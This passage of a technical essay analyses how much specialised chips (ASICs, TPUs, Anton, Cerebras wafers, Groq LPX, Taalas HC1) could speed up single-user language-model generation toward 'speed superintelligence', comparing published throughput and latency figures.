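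HumanEval programs are short, at about 300 tokens. Gwern's task could have taken up to 2,250 tokens, since the model wrote 1,500 per second for a second and a half. At DiffusionGemma's rate of 24 tokens per pass, that would take over 90 passes. To finish in 10 milliseconds, each pass could take only about 0.1 milliseconds, which is less time than the eight GPUs would need to read the weights. Ten milliseconds therefore looks possible for short, familiar programs. Longer ones would need faster memory, a much smaller model or code that uses far fewer tokens. The task would also need to have almost no fixed delays, because anything that doesn't speed up has to fit into the same 10 milliseconds.

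### The moving target

Small models keep improving, so a given level of ability becomes available at higher speeds. In 2025, according to *Text Generation by Diffusion*, Inception's Mercury Coder Small wrote 737 tokens per second, about twelve times as many as the 59 written by OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini. Mercury Coder Small also scored higher on at least four of six programming tests.

Inception has since made its models more capable while keeping their speed roughly constant. Mercury Coder Mini, its fastest model in 2025, wrote 1,109 tokens per second, and Mercury 3, released in October 2026, writes 1,068. According to Inception's *Diffusion at Scale*, Mercury 3 scores about three times as high on standard tests as the first Mercury and has more than 40 times as many weights in total, though the number active for each token may have grown much less. It outperforms GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku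 5.5, which OpenAI and Anthropic designed for speed, and runs four to eight times faster.

Models can run slower in everyday use than advertised. Inception's *Introducing Mercury 2.5* gives 1,107 tokens per second for the previous version, while Artificial Analysis' *Mercury 2.5 Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* reports a measured speed of 770.

The most capable models don't necessarily get faster, because developers can use the same improvements for larger models and longer reasoning. Moonshot's Kimi K3, for example, uses more than three times as many active weights per token as K2.6. In mid-2026, Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of AI Models across Intelligence, Performance, and Price* ranked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 as the most capable model and Mercury 2, a diffusion model, as the fastest, at 939 tokens per second. Kuleshov and colleagues point out that nobody has yet trained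 a diffusion model with as much data and computation as the best ordinary models.

Bostrom's definition of speed superintelligence requires a system to do everything a human mind can do, and that standard stays fixed as models improve. The first model to meet it will probably be large and reason at length, so it may be slower than other models of its time. Once models far exceed the standard, developers can trade some of the extra ability for speed by distilling them, removing layers or shortening their reasoning. Human-level thinking could then keep getting faster for years, even if each year's most capable model is no faster than the previous year's.

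## What specialised chips gained in the past

Some of the speedups that Gwern proposes would need new hardware. An ASIC, a chip designed for one kind of task, can be hundreds or thousands of times better at that task than a general-purpose processor, but most of the famous gains were in energy or throughput. A speedup that large for language models would make some of the larger claims about speed superintelligence look plausible, but few machines have reduced the time a long chain of dependent steps takes. The most successful did it largely by cutting communication delays.

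### Where the advantage comes from

A general-purpose processor spends very little of its energy on calculation, because it also has to fetch and decode each instruction, find the numbers it needs and store the result. *Understanding Sources of Inefficiency in General-Purpose Chips* (Hameed, Qadeer and colleagues, 2011) measured this overhead by turning four simple processors into a video encoder, one step at a time. At the start, each instruction took about 140 picojoules. The arithmetic in video compression mostly involves whole numbers of 8 to 16 bits and needs only a few tenths of a picojoule per operation. A chip designed solely for the same job (an ASIC) used 500 times less energy per frame than the original processors.

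Eliminating the energy used to fetch instructions would have improved efficiency by less than a third. Eliminating all energy use outside the arithmetic units would have improved it by a factor of 20, still far short of 500. To get closer, the researchers had to change how the processors did the arithmetic.

The researchers first added parallel units like those in ordinary CPUs and GPUs, so that one instruction worked on 8 to 18 numbers at once. They also merged common sequences of instructions. About 90% of the energy still went to overhead, because each instruction did so little arithmetic.

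They then built units for the particular algorithm. One step of video compression compares a 16 × 16 block of pixels with many positions in an earlier frame to find the best match. A custom unit made all 256 pixel comparisons in one clock cycle. Registers next to the unit held the pixels and could shift the whole image in any direction, so the processor rarely had to fetch the same pixel twice.

| Version | Speed for the same chip area | Energy per frame, relative to the ASIC | Speed of the serial coding step |
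|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose processors | 1 | 500 | 1 |
| With parallel units | 14 | 50 | 1.1 |
| With custom units | about 500 | 3 | 17 |

The last column is for the step that packs the finished data into as few bits as possible. This step is mostly sequential, so parallel units barely helped. It took only 1.6% of the original running time, compared with 56% for the search for matching blocks. But each step ran on its own processor, as on an assembly line, so the slowest step limited the speed of the whole process. Once the search was more than 35 times faster (56 ÷ 1.6), the packing step became the slowest.

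Hameed and colleagues made the serial step 17 times faster by combining several if-then decisions into single instructions and replacing a loop of unpredictable length with one instruction that almost always took the same time. The whole line could then run about 600 times faster than at the start (35 × 17).

Custom circuits can speed up serial work, but by much less than parallel work. Dally, Turakhia and Han conclude in *Domain-Specific Hardware Accelerators* that most of an accelerator's speedup comes from parallelism. Specialisation mainly reduces the chip area and energy each operation needs, so a chip of the same size and power can run more operations at once.

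A large energy saving doesn't have to make anything faster. Hameed and colleagues also compared the ASIC with a Pentium 4, a desktop processor. The ASIC used about 500 times less energy per frame, but it encoded 30 frames a second against an estimated 11 for the Pentium, which makes it only 2.7 times as fast. (The Pentium's software also took shortcuts that made the compression worse.)

### Chips built for one job

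The best-known special-purpose machines mostly raised throughput.

| Machine | Compared with | Gain | What improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue's chess chips, 1997 | A chess program on a PC | Roughly 10 to 20 times as many positions per second, per chip | Throughput |
| The EFF's DES cracker, 1998 | A 200 MHz Pentium | About 60 times as many keys per second, per chip | Throughput |
| Bitcoin mining chips, up to 2016 | An AMD Athlon 64 CPU | About 600,000 times as many hashes per second, per unit of chip area | Throughput |
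| Google's first TPU, 2015 | An 18-core Intel CPU | 29 times as many answers per second | Throughput under a time limit |
| The same TPU | The same CPU | 41 to 83 times as much work per watt | Energy |
| Anton, 2008 | General-purpose computers | More than 100 times as fast | Latency |
| Anton 3, 2021 | The fastest other supercomputer | More than 100 times as fast | Latency |

Deep Blue had 480 chess chips, each of which examined 2 to 2.5 million positions a second. A commercial program on a PC examined 100,000 to 200,000. Tournament rules fixed the thinking time, so IBM used the extra throughput to look further ahead rather than to move sooner.

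The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine to show that DES, then the US government's standard cipher, was too weak. The machine found a secret key in 56 hours by trying possible keys until one worked. Each search unit tested 2.5 million keys a second, only about two and a half times as many as a Pentium. Most of the gain came from putting 24 units on a chip and more than 1,800 chips in the machine, which could all work in parallel because no trial depends on the result of another.

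Bitcoin miners also search by trial and error. They apply a scrambling function, SHA-256, to different inputs until one output is small enough. *The Accelerator Wall* (Fuchs and Wentzlaff, 2019) found that, for the same chip area, the best mining chips computed about 600,000 times as many hashes per second as an early CPU. The time to compute a single hash fell much less, by a factor of about ten. The CPUs that first mined Bitcoin computed roughly a million hashes a second per core, or one per microsecond. Each hash needs 128 successive rounds of scrambling, which take 91 nanoseconds on a 1.4 GHz chip that completes one round per cycle.

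Google started designing its Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) in 2013, when it projected that three minutes of voice search a day per user would require twice as many data centres. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) describes the chip, which has a grid of 65,536 units that multiply and add 8-bit numbers. An 8-bit multiplication can take a sixth of the energy and chip area of a 16-bit floating-point one. Each unit passes numbers directly to its neighbours, so the chip reads its large on-chip memory less often. Control logic takes up just 2% of the chip.

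One of Google's applications had to answer 99% of requests within 7 milliseconds. All three chips that the researchers compared did more work in larger batches, but the CPU and the GPU had to keep their batches small to meet the limit.

| Chip | Batch size at about 7 milliseconds | Answers per second | Answers per second without the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel CPU | 16 | 5,482 | 13,194 |
| Nvidia K80 GPU | 16 | 13,461 | 36,465 |
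| TPU | 200 | 225,000 | 280,000 |

With the limit on response time, the TPU answered 17 times as many requests per second as the GPU. Without it, the lead would have been less than eight times. Jouppi and colleagues attribute this to the TPU's simplicity. CPUs and GPUs have many features that raise average throughput but make the time for any one request less predictable. The TPU answered more requests in the same time, but it didn't answer any single request much sooner than the CPU or GPU did.

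The TPU did worst on an LSTM, an older type of network that resembles a language model and processes a sequence one step at a time. On this network, the TPU was only 1.2 times as fast as the CPU and no faster than the GPU, largely because its memory delivered 34 GB per second against the GPU's 160. In a simulation, quadrupling the memory bandwidth made the two LSTMs tested about three times faster, while quadrupling the clock rate hardly helped them.

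### Anton

The Anton machines are the best precedent for speed superintelligence because they sped up a computation that has to run in sequence. They simulate molecular dynamics, the movement of atoms in proteins and other molecules. At each step, the computer calculates the forces on every atom and moves the atoms slightly. It needs these new positions to calculate the next step.

Atoms vibrate so fast that each step of a protein simulation can cover only about 2.5 femtoseconds (millionths of a billionth of a second). Many important changes in proteins take microseconds or milliseconds, and simulating one millisecond takes about 400 billion steps. According to D. E. Shaw Research (2008), which built Anton, this would have taken years on the most powerful computers of the time, whereas scientists could wait months at most. To finish in three months, a machine must complete each step in about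 20 microseconds.

Adding ordinary processors wasn't enough, because communication delays increasingly limit how much faster a problem of fixed size can be solved (Chow, Deneroff and colleagues, 2010, *Exploiting 162-Nanosecond End-to-End Communication Latency on Anton*).

Anton's designers shortened both the calculation and the communication delays. They connected 512 identical ASICs in a three-dimensional grid that matched the simulated space, so that each chip handled the atoms in one region and exchanged data mostly with its neighbours. Fixed circuits did the calculations that take up most of a simulation, and a programmable part of each chip did the rest. The designers also developed algorithms that needed less communication. A message took as little as 162 nanoseconds to travel from one chip to another. *Overcoming Communication Latency Barriers in Massively Parallel Scientific Computation*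 (Dror, Grossman and colleagues, 2011) reports that communication on the critical path took less than 3% as long as on the comparison machine.

Anton made it possible to simulate a protein for a full millisecond. *Millisecond-Scale Molecular Dynamics Simulations on Anton* (Shaw, Dror and colleagues) puts this at about 100 times longer than earlier simulations. Later Anton machines kept this lead. *Anton 3* (Shaw and Moraes, 2021) reports that the third machine was about ten times faster than the second and over a hundred times faster than any other supercomputer available. The paper's subtitle refers to twenty microseconds of simulation "before lunch", which is 8 billion steps. If the morning is four hours long, each step takes 1.8 microseconds, including communication between chips.

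These comparisons come from Anton's own designers. If they are right, Anton's lead over general-purpose machines was about the same in 2021 as in 2008. The first Anton was ahead by a factor of about a hundred, and later versions had to improve just to keep that lead.

### Choosing a fair baseline

A speedup depends as much on the slower machine as on the faster one. In the late 2000s, many papers reported that GPUs ran scientific programs 10 to 1,000 times faster than CPUs. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2010), in *Debunking the 100X GPU vs. CPU Myth*, optimised 14 highly parallel calculations for both kinds of chip and found that the GPU was only 2.5 times faster on average.

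| Calculation | Speedup in earlier papers | Speedup in Lee and colleagues' test |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid flow (lattice Boltzmann method) | 114 | 5 |
| Pricing options by random sampling | 50 | 1.8 |
| Multiplying sparse matrices by vectors | 50 | 1.9 |
| Fast Fourier transform | 40 | 3 |
| Counting pixels by brightness (histogram) | 40 | 1.8 |

Some earlier studies compared a powerful GPU with a laptop CPU, and many optimised only the GPU's program. The new results are close to what you would expect from the hardware, since the GPU had 4.7 times the CPU's memory bandwidth and three to six times its peak arithmetic rate at ordinary precision. The largest gain was 14.9 times, for detecting collisions between objects, where the program could use the GPU's circuits for drawing textures in games.

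Two of the calculations ran more slowly on the GPU. One was a step in game physics that must finish each of many small batches before starting the next. Synchronising the GPU's processors between batches took about ten times as long as on the CPU, so the whole calculation took 1.9 times as long. Language models have a similar problem when they write for a single user, because the chips do little work between exchanges of data.

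Lee and colleagues all worked at Intel, which makes CPUs. The blogger mrb objected in *Debunking Intel's Attempt to Debunk the GPU Performance Myth* that they had compared a recent CPU with a two-year-old GPU that was two generations behind. A newer GPU would have widened the gap, but not from 2.5 times to 100 times. Lee and colleagues also left out the time to copy data to the GPU, which made the GPU look better.

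Baselines affect the other cases too. The TPU's figure of 41 to 83 times as much work per watt excludes the power of the server that controls it. Including the server lowers the figure to 17 to 34 times. Reported gains can also grow as people cite them. *Arch2030* (Ceze, Hill and Wenisch, 2016), a report on the future of computer architecture, credits specialised hardware with up to 10,000 times better energy efficiency. It cites the 2010 version of the video encoder study, but the 2011 version gives a figure of 500 times.

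The same caution applies to new AI chips. A chip that ran GLM-5.1 ten times faster than GPUs with ordinary software would be only about three times faster than the same GPUs with TileRT.

### The accelerator wall

Specialised chips also benefit from general progress in transistors. Fuchs and Wentzlaff tried to separate the two. They used the datasheets of 1,612 CPUs and 1,001 GPUs to model how much faster a chip should be because of its size, power supply and transistors. Dividing the actual gain by the predicted one gives what they call the chip specialization return:

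*gain from design = total gain ÷ gain expected from the hardware*

If a new chip does twice as much arithmetic as its rival but has four times as many equally fast transistors, its gain from design is a factor of 0.5, because it does half as much arithmetic per transistor. "Design" here covers everything apart from the physical chip, including algorithms and software.

They applied the method to four kinds of chip, and then forecast how much further each could improve before transistors stopped shrinking.

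| Chips | Total gain in speed | Gain from design | Forecast further gain in speed | Forecast further gain in energy efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video decoders | 64 | Below 1 for the fastest chips | 3 to 130 | 1.2 to 14 |
| GPUs running games | up to 16 | 1.0 to 1.6 | 1.4 to 2.5 | 1.4 to 1.7 |
| Image recognition on FPGAs | 9 to 24 | up to 6 | 2.1 to 3.4 | 2.7 to 3.5 |
| Bitcoin mining ASICs | 510 | 1.7 | 2 to 20 | 1.4 to 5 |

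Almost all the improvement in chips for video decoding, game graphics and cryptocurrency mining came from having more and better transistors. The exception was image recognition by neural networks, a new field in which researchers were still finding better algorithms.

In Bitcoin mining, design mattered most in the move from CPUs to the first specialised chip. The best mining chip was about 600 times better than the first and about 600,000 times better than the CPU, so the first was already about a thousand times better than the CPU. Of the later 600-fold gain, better transistors contributed a factor of about 300 and better design a factor of about two. Fuchs and Wentzlaff found only one notable later change to the algorithm, which gave a one-time improvement of 20%.

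They argue that this pattern holds generally because there are only so many ways to arrange a given calculation on a given number of transistors, and that specialised chips will hit an "accelerator wall" once transistors stop improving. In a summary for the blog Computer Architecture Today, they write that "optimization gains are non-recurring". The features that make a task suitable for a custom chip, such as a simple and stable algorithm, also let designers use up the available improvements quickly.

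The forecasts extend the past relationship between hardware and performance to chips with 5-nanometre transistors, which the industry's roadmap then treated as the final generation. A straight line gives the higher number in each range and a logarithmic curve the lower one. The ranges for video decoders are too wide to show much about where the limit is. Heat lowers the limits. In the model, a large 5-nanometre chip could do about 1,000 times the work of a small 45-nanometre chip, but only about 300 times if it had to stay below 800 watts.

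The paper also gives a theoretical limit that matters more for a chain of thought. Even with unlimited hardware, a specialised chip can shorten the critical path only by looking up the answer in a table that doubles in size with every extra bit of input.

### AI chips since 2019

Transistors kept shrinking past 5 nanometres, so the forecast's premise was wrong. Still, a simplified version of its method can show how much of the progress in AI chips came from design. The table uses Nvidia's published speeds for 16-bit matrix arithmetic, without the doubling Nvidia quotes for when the chip can skip zeros.

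| GPU | Year | Transistors | Trillion operations per second | Operations per second per transistor | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | 2016 | 15 billion | 21 | 1,400 | 0.7 TB/s |
| V100 | 2017 | 21 billion | 125 | 5,900 | 0.9 TB/s |
| A100 | 2020 | 54 billion | 312 | 5,800 | 2.0 TB/s |
| H100 | 2022 | 80 billion | 989 | 12,400 | 3.4 TB/s |
| B200 | 2024 | 208 billion | 2,250 | 10,800 | 8.0 TB/s |

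The largest jump in operations per transistor came in 2017, when Nvidia added circuits built for multiplying matrices. Between the V100 and the B200, the arithmetic rate rose 18-fold and the number of transistors rose tenfold, so arithmetic per transistor rose 1.8-fold, including the effect of higher clock rates. The H100 and the B200 both use transistors of the 5-nanometre generation, and the B200 does no more arithmetic per transistor than the H100. It is faster mainly because it joins two large chips in one package and uses more power. Fuchs and Wentzlaff had suggested combining chips this way as one route past the accelerator wall.

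Designers have also made chips faster by using numbers with fewer bits. The B200 can do four times as many operations per second on 4-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. Counting 4-bit operations raises the total increase since the V100 to 72-fold, and the part not due to extra transistors to about 7-fold. Designers can't keep reducing the number of bits for long, because two more halvings would take them from four bits to one.

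In arithmetic, AI chips have followed the expected pattern, with one large gain from specialisation and then slower progress that depends mostly on more transistors and fewer bits per number. The pattern doesn't hold for the speed of a single conversation. By the paper's definition, better software and algorithms count as gains from design, and TileRT and speculative decoding each made models several times faster on existing GPUs. Newer hardware sped up single conversations much less than it sped up arithmetic. In Erdil's model, the top speed of Llama 3 70B rose by only 45% between the V100 and the H100, although the H100 does 16-bit arithmetic eight times as fast.

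### Specialised for throughput

GPUs and TPUs already have most of the features that made the video encoder efficient. They use narrow numbers and dense grids of arithmetic units, and a single matrix instruction on an A100 performs 2,048 multiplications and additions, so there is very little instruction-handling overhead per operation. A new AI chip therefore can't save a factor of 500 by removing that overhead. Hameed and colleagues point out that custom circuits save little energy when a program spends most of it on memory. A language model writing for one user is close to this case because it does so little arithmetic per byte.

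Designers optimised specialised chips for throughput. *KHARMA* (Prather, 2024), a chapter about software for simulating black holes, explains that specialised processors leave out features that speed up a single program, such as guessing the next instructions, and use the space for more parallel units. Prather's figures imply that GPU arithmetic rates grew by about 40% a year between 2006 and 2023. The speed of a single CPU core, which is closer to serial speed, has grown by only about 9% a year since 2008, when power limits ended the rapid rise in clock rates.

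Jouppi and colleagues predicted in 2017 that GPUs would find strict time limits harder to meet because of this emphasis on throughput. The first large gain from specialising for latency may therefore still be available, at least in part. (Several chips on sale in 2026 already aim for it.)

Anton suggests that specialised chips could make AI much faster, though probably not a hundred times faster. The fastest GPU service for Kimi K2.6 in May 2026 generated about 146 tokens per second, so a hundredfold speedup would bring it to 14,600, or about 2,750 times human reading speed. The gain would probably be smaller because Anton only tracks the atoms in a molecule and the water around it, while K2.6 has to read 16 GB of weights for every token. The supercomputers that Anton beat also had slower connections than today's GPUs.

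Each exchange of data between GPUs takes at least 1.4 microseconds, which limits Llama 3 70B to about 4,400 tokens per second. If each exchange took 162 nanoseconds, like a message on the first Anton, the limit would be about 38,600 tokens per second. A real exchange would take longer, because every chip has to combine results from all the others and the vectors they exchange are much larger than Anton's short messages.

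General progress in chips won't close this gap by itself. Shim, Greskamp and colleagues (2022), who designed Anton 3's network, note that the bandwidth and latency of connections between chips are improving more slowly than the computing capacity within them. They had to design new hardware for the network as well as for the arithmetic.

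## Chips built for fast language models

By 2026 several companies were selling or demonstrating chips designed to produce the next token of a single conversation as quickly as possible, rather than to serve as many conversations as possible. All of them keep a model's weights beside the arithmetic circuits, so a pass doesn't have to wait for separate memory chips. They differ in how much their designers fix in advance. On NVIDIA's Groq 3 LPX, software plans every operation before a model starts, but the same hardware can run many models. Cerebras's machines can also run many models, although each large model occupies a long row of wafers. Taalas's HC1 can run only one model, because the model's weights are part of the circuit.

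### Groq 3 LPX

NVIDIA licensed the technology of the chip maker Groq in December 2025 and took on much of its design team, according to heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon*. VentureBeat (2026) calls the deal a $20 billion acquisition. The Groq 3 LPX is a rack of 256 chips with 128 GB of SRAM, half a gigabyte per chip. The weights stay in this SRAM, spread across all the chips. The system relies heavily on tensor parallelism, so it needs very fast communication between chips.

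With messages this small, most of the delay comes before any data moves. NVIDIA calls this part of the delay first-bit latency. In that time, the chips choose a link, check that the sender and receiver are ready, and resolve conflicts when two chips try to use the same link at once.

LPX avoids most of this delay by scheduling data transfers in advance. Each operation on its chips takes a fixed number of clock cycles, so the compiler, the program that translates a model into instructions, can calculate when each result will be ready and which link will be free. The sending chip transmits on the scheduled cycle, and the receiving chip uses the data on the cycle it arrives, so neither has to send a request or a confirmation.

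The chips also send results before a multiplication has finished. The compiler schedules work in pieces of 320 bytes, and a chip sends each piece as soon as it has calculated it. Every chip has 96 links that each carry 112 billion bits a second, so one piece occupies a link for about 23 nanoseconds. A complete exchange between GPUs takes at least 1,404 nanoseconds. (The comparison flatters LPX, because the 23 nanoseconds leave out the time the signal takes to travel and any chips it passes through on the way.)

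Artificial Analysis timed Gemma 4 31B, a Google model that uses all of its 31 billion weights for every token, on an LPX system in one of NVIDIA's data centres. The model generated a median of 3,382 tokens per second after a 10,000-token prompt and 3,431 after a 100,000-token prompt, so the longer context didn't slow it down. In NVIDIA's own test on programming questions, the median was 4,767 tokens per second, and a fifth of the answers exceeded 5,520. The higher speed on code may mean the system used speculative decoding, because code is easier to draft than most text.

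At 16 bits per weight, this model takes up 62 GB. Eight B200 GPUs could read that about 1,030 times a second, which limits them to about 1,030 tokens a second at one token per pass. LPX is over three times as fast as that limit. If its chips read their SRAM as fast as the similar chip that Davies and colleagues modelled, reading the weights probably takes less than 1% of the 291 microseconds LPX spends on each token.

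Half a gigabyte per chip is very little, however. Kimi K2.6's 500 GB of weights would fill four LPX racks and leave almost no room for a KV cache. For large models, NVIDIA pairs LPX with racks of its Vera Rubin GPUs and proposes several ways to divide the work:

- The GPUs read the prompt and hand over the KV cache, and LPX does all the writing.
- The GPUs keep the cache and compute attention, while LPX runs the feed-forward parts. The current token's data then has to travel between racks for every layer with full attention.
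- LPX runs a small draft model, and the GPUs check its guesses. This speeds up only the drafting, and checking usually takes longer.

The measurements so far are for a model that does the same calculations for every token, which suits a fixed timetable. A mixture-of-experts model selects some of its weights during the pass, so its data traffic is harder to plan. NVIDIA has published a projection but no measurements for a model with 2 trillion weights.

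### Cerebras CS-3 and CS-4

Each of Cerebras's wafer-sized processors divides its 44 GB of SRAM among 900,000 small cores, or about 49 KB per core, according to Cerebras (2026). Since every core reads its own share, the CS-3 system has a total bandwidth of 21 PB (21,000 TB) per second.

Large models run as a pipeline across many wafers. VentureBeat reports that Kimi K2.6 occupies about 20 CS-3 systems. All the experts in a layer share a wafer, so choosing between them never requires an extra transfer between wafers.

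The CS-4, which Cerebras announced in August 2026, runs the same wafer as the CS-3 at twice the clock rate. This doubles the bandwidth to 43 PB per second but nearly doubles the power. Xie and colleagues put the power of a three-wafer rack at 125 to 135 kilowatts, or about 43 kilowatts per wafer, compared with 23 for a CS-3. The wafer still holds 44 GB, so each model needs as many wafers as before.

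Artificial Analysis measured Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, at 1,936 tokens per second on Cerebras, or 517 microseconds per token. The model's 16 GB of 16-bit weights fit on one wafer, so no data has to move between wafers, and a CS-3 could read all the weights in less than a microsecond. Nearly all of the 517 microseconds must therefore go on arithmetic, messages between cores, and the software that delivers the text to the user.

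SRAM capacity limits how many long conversations a system can hold. Twenty wafers have 880 GB of SRAM, and K2.6's weights take up 500 GB of it, which leaves 380 GB. A conversation that fills K2.6's context has a KV cache of 18.4 GB, so the system could hold at most 20 such conversations. Xie and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion weights and a context of a million tokens, needs at least about 20 wafers, and about 40 to serve 256 requests at once.

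They expected customers such as OpenAI to save memory on Cerebras by limiting the context of GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's flagship model, to 256,000 tokens. Eight days later, Cerebras said the context settings were the same as on OpenAI's standard service, for which OpenAI's document *GPT-5.6 Sol* lists 1.05 million tokens.

### Taalas HC1

The Canadian start-up Taalas goes furthest in specialisation. Its first chip, the HC1, has the weights of Llama 3.1 8B fixed in its transistors, so it never fetches them from memory. A small amount of SRAM holds the KV cache. The chip has 53 billion transistors, including those in its arithmetic circuits, which is fewer than seven for each of the model's 8 billion weights. Storing a 3-bit weight in SRAM would take 18 transistors.

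A token passes through all 32 layers of the model without leaving the chip. Taalas reports more than 17,000 tokens per second for each user, or about 59 microseconds per token. That is 1.8 microseconds per layer, not much longer than GPUs need for one exchange of data. The 17,000 figure comes from Taalas's own laboratory, but a reporter for heise online got almost 16,000 tokens per second from the public demonstration.

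On the same model, heise online lists 1,936 tokens per second for Cerebras, 916 for the chip maker SambaNova, 609 for Groq's older chips and about 230 for an Nvidia H200. The HC1 is about nine times as fast as Cerebras and 73 times as fast as the H200. But the H200 figure is a weak baseline, because Taneja and colleagues got about 700 tokens per second from eight H200s on this model. The HC1 is 24 times as fast as that.

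To fit the model on one chip, Taalas had to store its weights at very low precision, mostly 3 bits each with some at 6. This clearly makes the model's answers worse, according to The Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1*, whose author worked for Taalas on evaluation and quantization. The next version, HC2, will use standard 4-bit numbers.

The HC1 can never run a different model. Customers can change the context length and adjust the model with LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that the chip keeps in SRAM. But Llama 3.1 was more than a year and a half old when Taalas presented the chip in February 2026. Taalas hopes to keep up with new models by making new chips quickly. According to CBINEWS's *AMD收购Taalas* (2026), only two of the chip's more than 100 layers of material change between models, and a new design takes about two months. Even so, a chip for Kimi K2.6 would soon have been out of date,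 because Moonshot released that model in April 2026 and its successor later the same year.

Larger models will need many chips. HC2 is meant for models of about 20 billion weights, so K2.6 would need about 50 chips, although each token uses only 3% of the model's weights. Taalas has simulated DeepSeek-R1 at about 12,000 tokens per second. That model has 671 billion weights, so it would need 34 chips at 20 billion weights per chip. If each token went through the chips in a line, each chip would have about 2.5 microseconds to do its share of the work and pass the token on. The fastest connection between CS-4 wafers takes 2 microseconds alone, so Taalas would need much faster links.

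The chip maker AMD evidently thinks the approach has a future. On 6 August, it announced an agreement to buy Taalas, and it plans to build systems that combine Taalas's technology with its own GPUs (AMD, 2026). AMD completed the purchase on 17 November for about $2.9 billion, of which up to $1.4 billion is conditional, according to *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략* (박, 2026).

### Speeds in 2026

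GPT-5.6 Sol is the most capable model with a published speed on Cerebras. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) reports speeds of up to 750 tokens per second on the CS-3, up to 14 times the standard speed, which implies a standard speed of about 54 tokens per second. Cerebras says both services use the same weights and precision. The table lists this speed with others from 2026. Artificial Analysis counts every model's output with the same tokeniser, so its figures are the easiest to compare.

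| Model | Hardware | Date | Tokens per second per user | Multiple of reading speed | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Taalas HC1 | February | 17,000 | 3,200 | Taalas |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Cerebras | by February | 1,936 | 365 | Artificial Analysis |
| Gemma 4 31B | Groq 3 LPX | 2026 | 3,431 | 650 | Artificial Analysis |
| GLM-5.1 (744 billion weights) | Eight B200s with TileRT | August | 494 | 93 | SemiAnalysis |
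| MiMo-V2.5-Pro (1.02 trillion) | Eight GPUs with TileRT | June | over 1,000 | 190 | Xiaomi |
| Kimi K2.6 (1 trillion) | Cerebras CS-3 | May | 981 | 185 | Artificial Analysis |
| Kimi K2.6 | Fastest GPU service | May | 146 | 28 | Artificial Analysis |
| Kimi K2.6 | Median service | May | 43 | 8 | Artificial Analysis |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (size not public) | Cerebras CS-3 | August | up to 750 | 140 | OpenAI |
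| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard service | August | about 54 | 10 | OpenAI |

The HC1 reaches about a third of the 53,000 tokens per second that would match Bostrom's emulation, but only with a small model that falls far short of human ability. The large models in the table reach at most about 1,000. Using a smaller model on the same hardware doesn't always increase speed much. OpenAI claims just over 1,000 tokens per second for GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a reduced coding model that also runs on Cerebras, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark on Cerebras chips*.

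Estimates of how fast GPUs can go range from about 100 to 3,000 tokens per second, largely because they describe different things.

| Tokens per second per user | What the figure describes |
|---|---|
| 3,047 | The limit set by memory bandwidth for GLM-5 with 4-bit weights on eight B200s, at one token per pass |
| Over 1,000 | MiMo-V2.5-Pro writing predictable code, with TileRT and drafts of eight tokens |
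| 340 to 494 | GLM-5.1 with 8-bit weights, with TileRT and one user per server |
| 181 to 256 | GLM-5.1 with 4-bit weights and the best ordinary software |
| 200 | Xie and colleagues' theoretical maximum for Blackwell GPUs |
| 100 | Their estimate for Blackwell GPUs with a realistic number of users |

Shan and colleagues calculated the figure of 3,047 and stress that real GPUs fall far short of it. SemiAnalysis published the theoretical maximum of 200 nine days after reporting 494 from TileRT, so that maximum can only apply to ordinary software. The estimate of 100 is closer to what GPU customers usually get.

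Forecasts for the new chips are higher than anything measured so far, and some look optimistic. Xie and colleagues expect leading models to run at 2,000 tokens per second on the CS-3 and almost 4,000 on the CS-4. But GPT-5.6 Sol reaches at most 750 on the CS-3, and K2.6 reached 981. If the CS-4 doubles those speeds, the two models will run at 1,500 and about 1,960.

Cerebras' *The Fastest AI Just Got Faster* claims more than 1,000 tokens per second on the CS-4 for models with over 10 trillion weights. The delays between wafers don't rule this out. At 4 bits per weight, 10 trillion weights take up 5 TB and fill 114 wafers. At 2 microseconds per hop, a pass would spend 0.23 milliseconds moving between wafers, out of the 1 millisecond available per token. The system would need 38 racks and about 5 megawatts.

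Cerebras also plans to double its speed roughly every year. At that pace, K2.6 would go from 981 tokens per second to 53,000 in a little under six years. However, Cerebras doubled the speed with the CS-4 by putting almost twice as much power into the same wafer, which it can't do many times.

### Two thousand times the bandwidth, thirty times the speed

Cerebras advertises the CS-4 as having about 2,000 times the memory bandwidth of Rubin, NVIDIA's latest GPU, but claims only up to 30 times the speed of GPUs. Amdahl's law offers a simple explanation. Suppose the wafer makes memory reads 2,000 times faster and everything else takes as long as before. If *p* is the share of the GPU's time that goes on reading, then

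*1/30 = (1 − p) + p/2,000*

and *p* is 96.7%. The remaining 3.3% of the original time is enough to hold the speedup to 30. For a GPU system that takes 10 milliseconds per token, reading would fall from 9.67 milliseconds to 0.005, while the other 0.33 milliseconds would stay the same. Doubling the bandwidth again would make the system less than 1% faster.

This casts doubt on the reasoning of Xie and colleagues, who expect the CS-4 to be nearly twice as fast as the CS-3 because it has twice the memory bandwidth. If reading memory takes so little of the time, the higher clock rate helps mainly by speeding up the arithmetic and the messages between cores.

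The 3.3% is only a rough guide, because the bandwidth figure compares one wafer with one GPU, and companies serve large models on several GPUs. When GPUs split each layer between them, a single conversation gets their combined bandwidth, while a conversation on a pipeline of wafers gets the bandwidth of only one wafer at a time.

| Comparison | Bandwidth ratio | Speed ratio | Share of the original time left unaccelerated |
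|---|---|---|---|
| CS-4 and one Rubin GPU | 2,000 | 30 (claimed) | 3.3% |
| CS-4 and eight Rubin GPUs | 250 | 30 (claimed) | 2.9% |
| CS-4 and 72 Rubin GPUs | 28 | 30 (claimed) | No solution |
| CS-3 and one B200, speeds for Kimi K2.6 | 2,600 | 6.7 (measured) | 15% |

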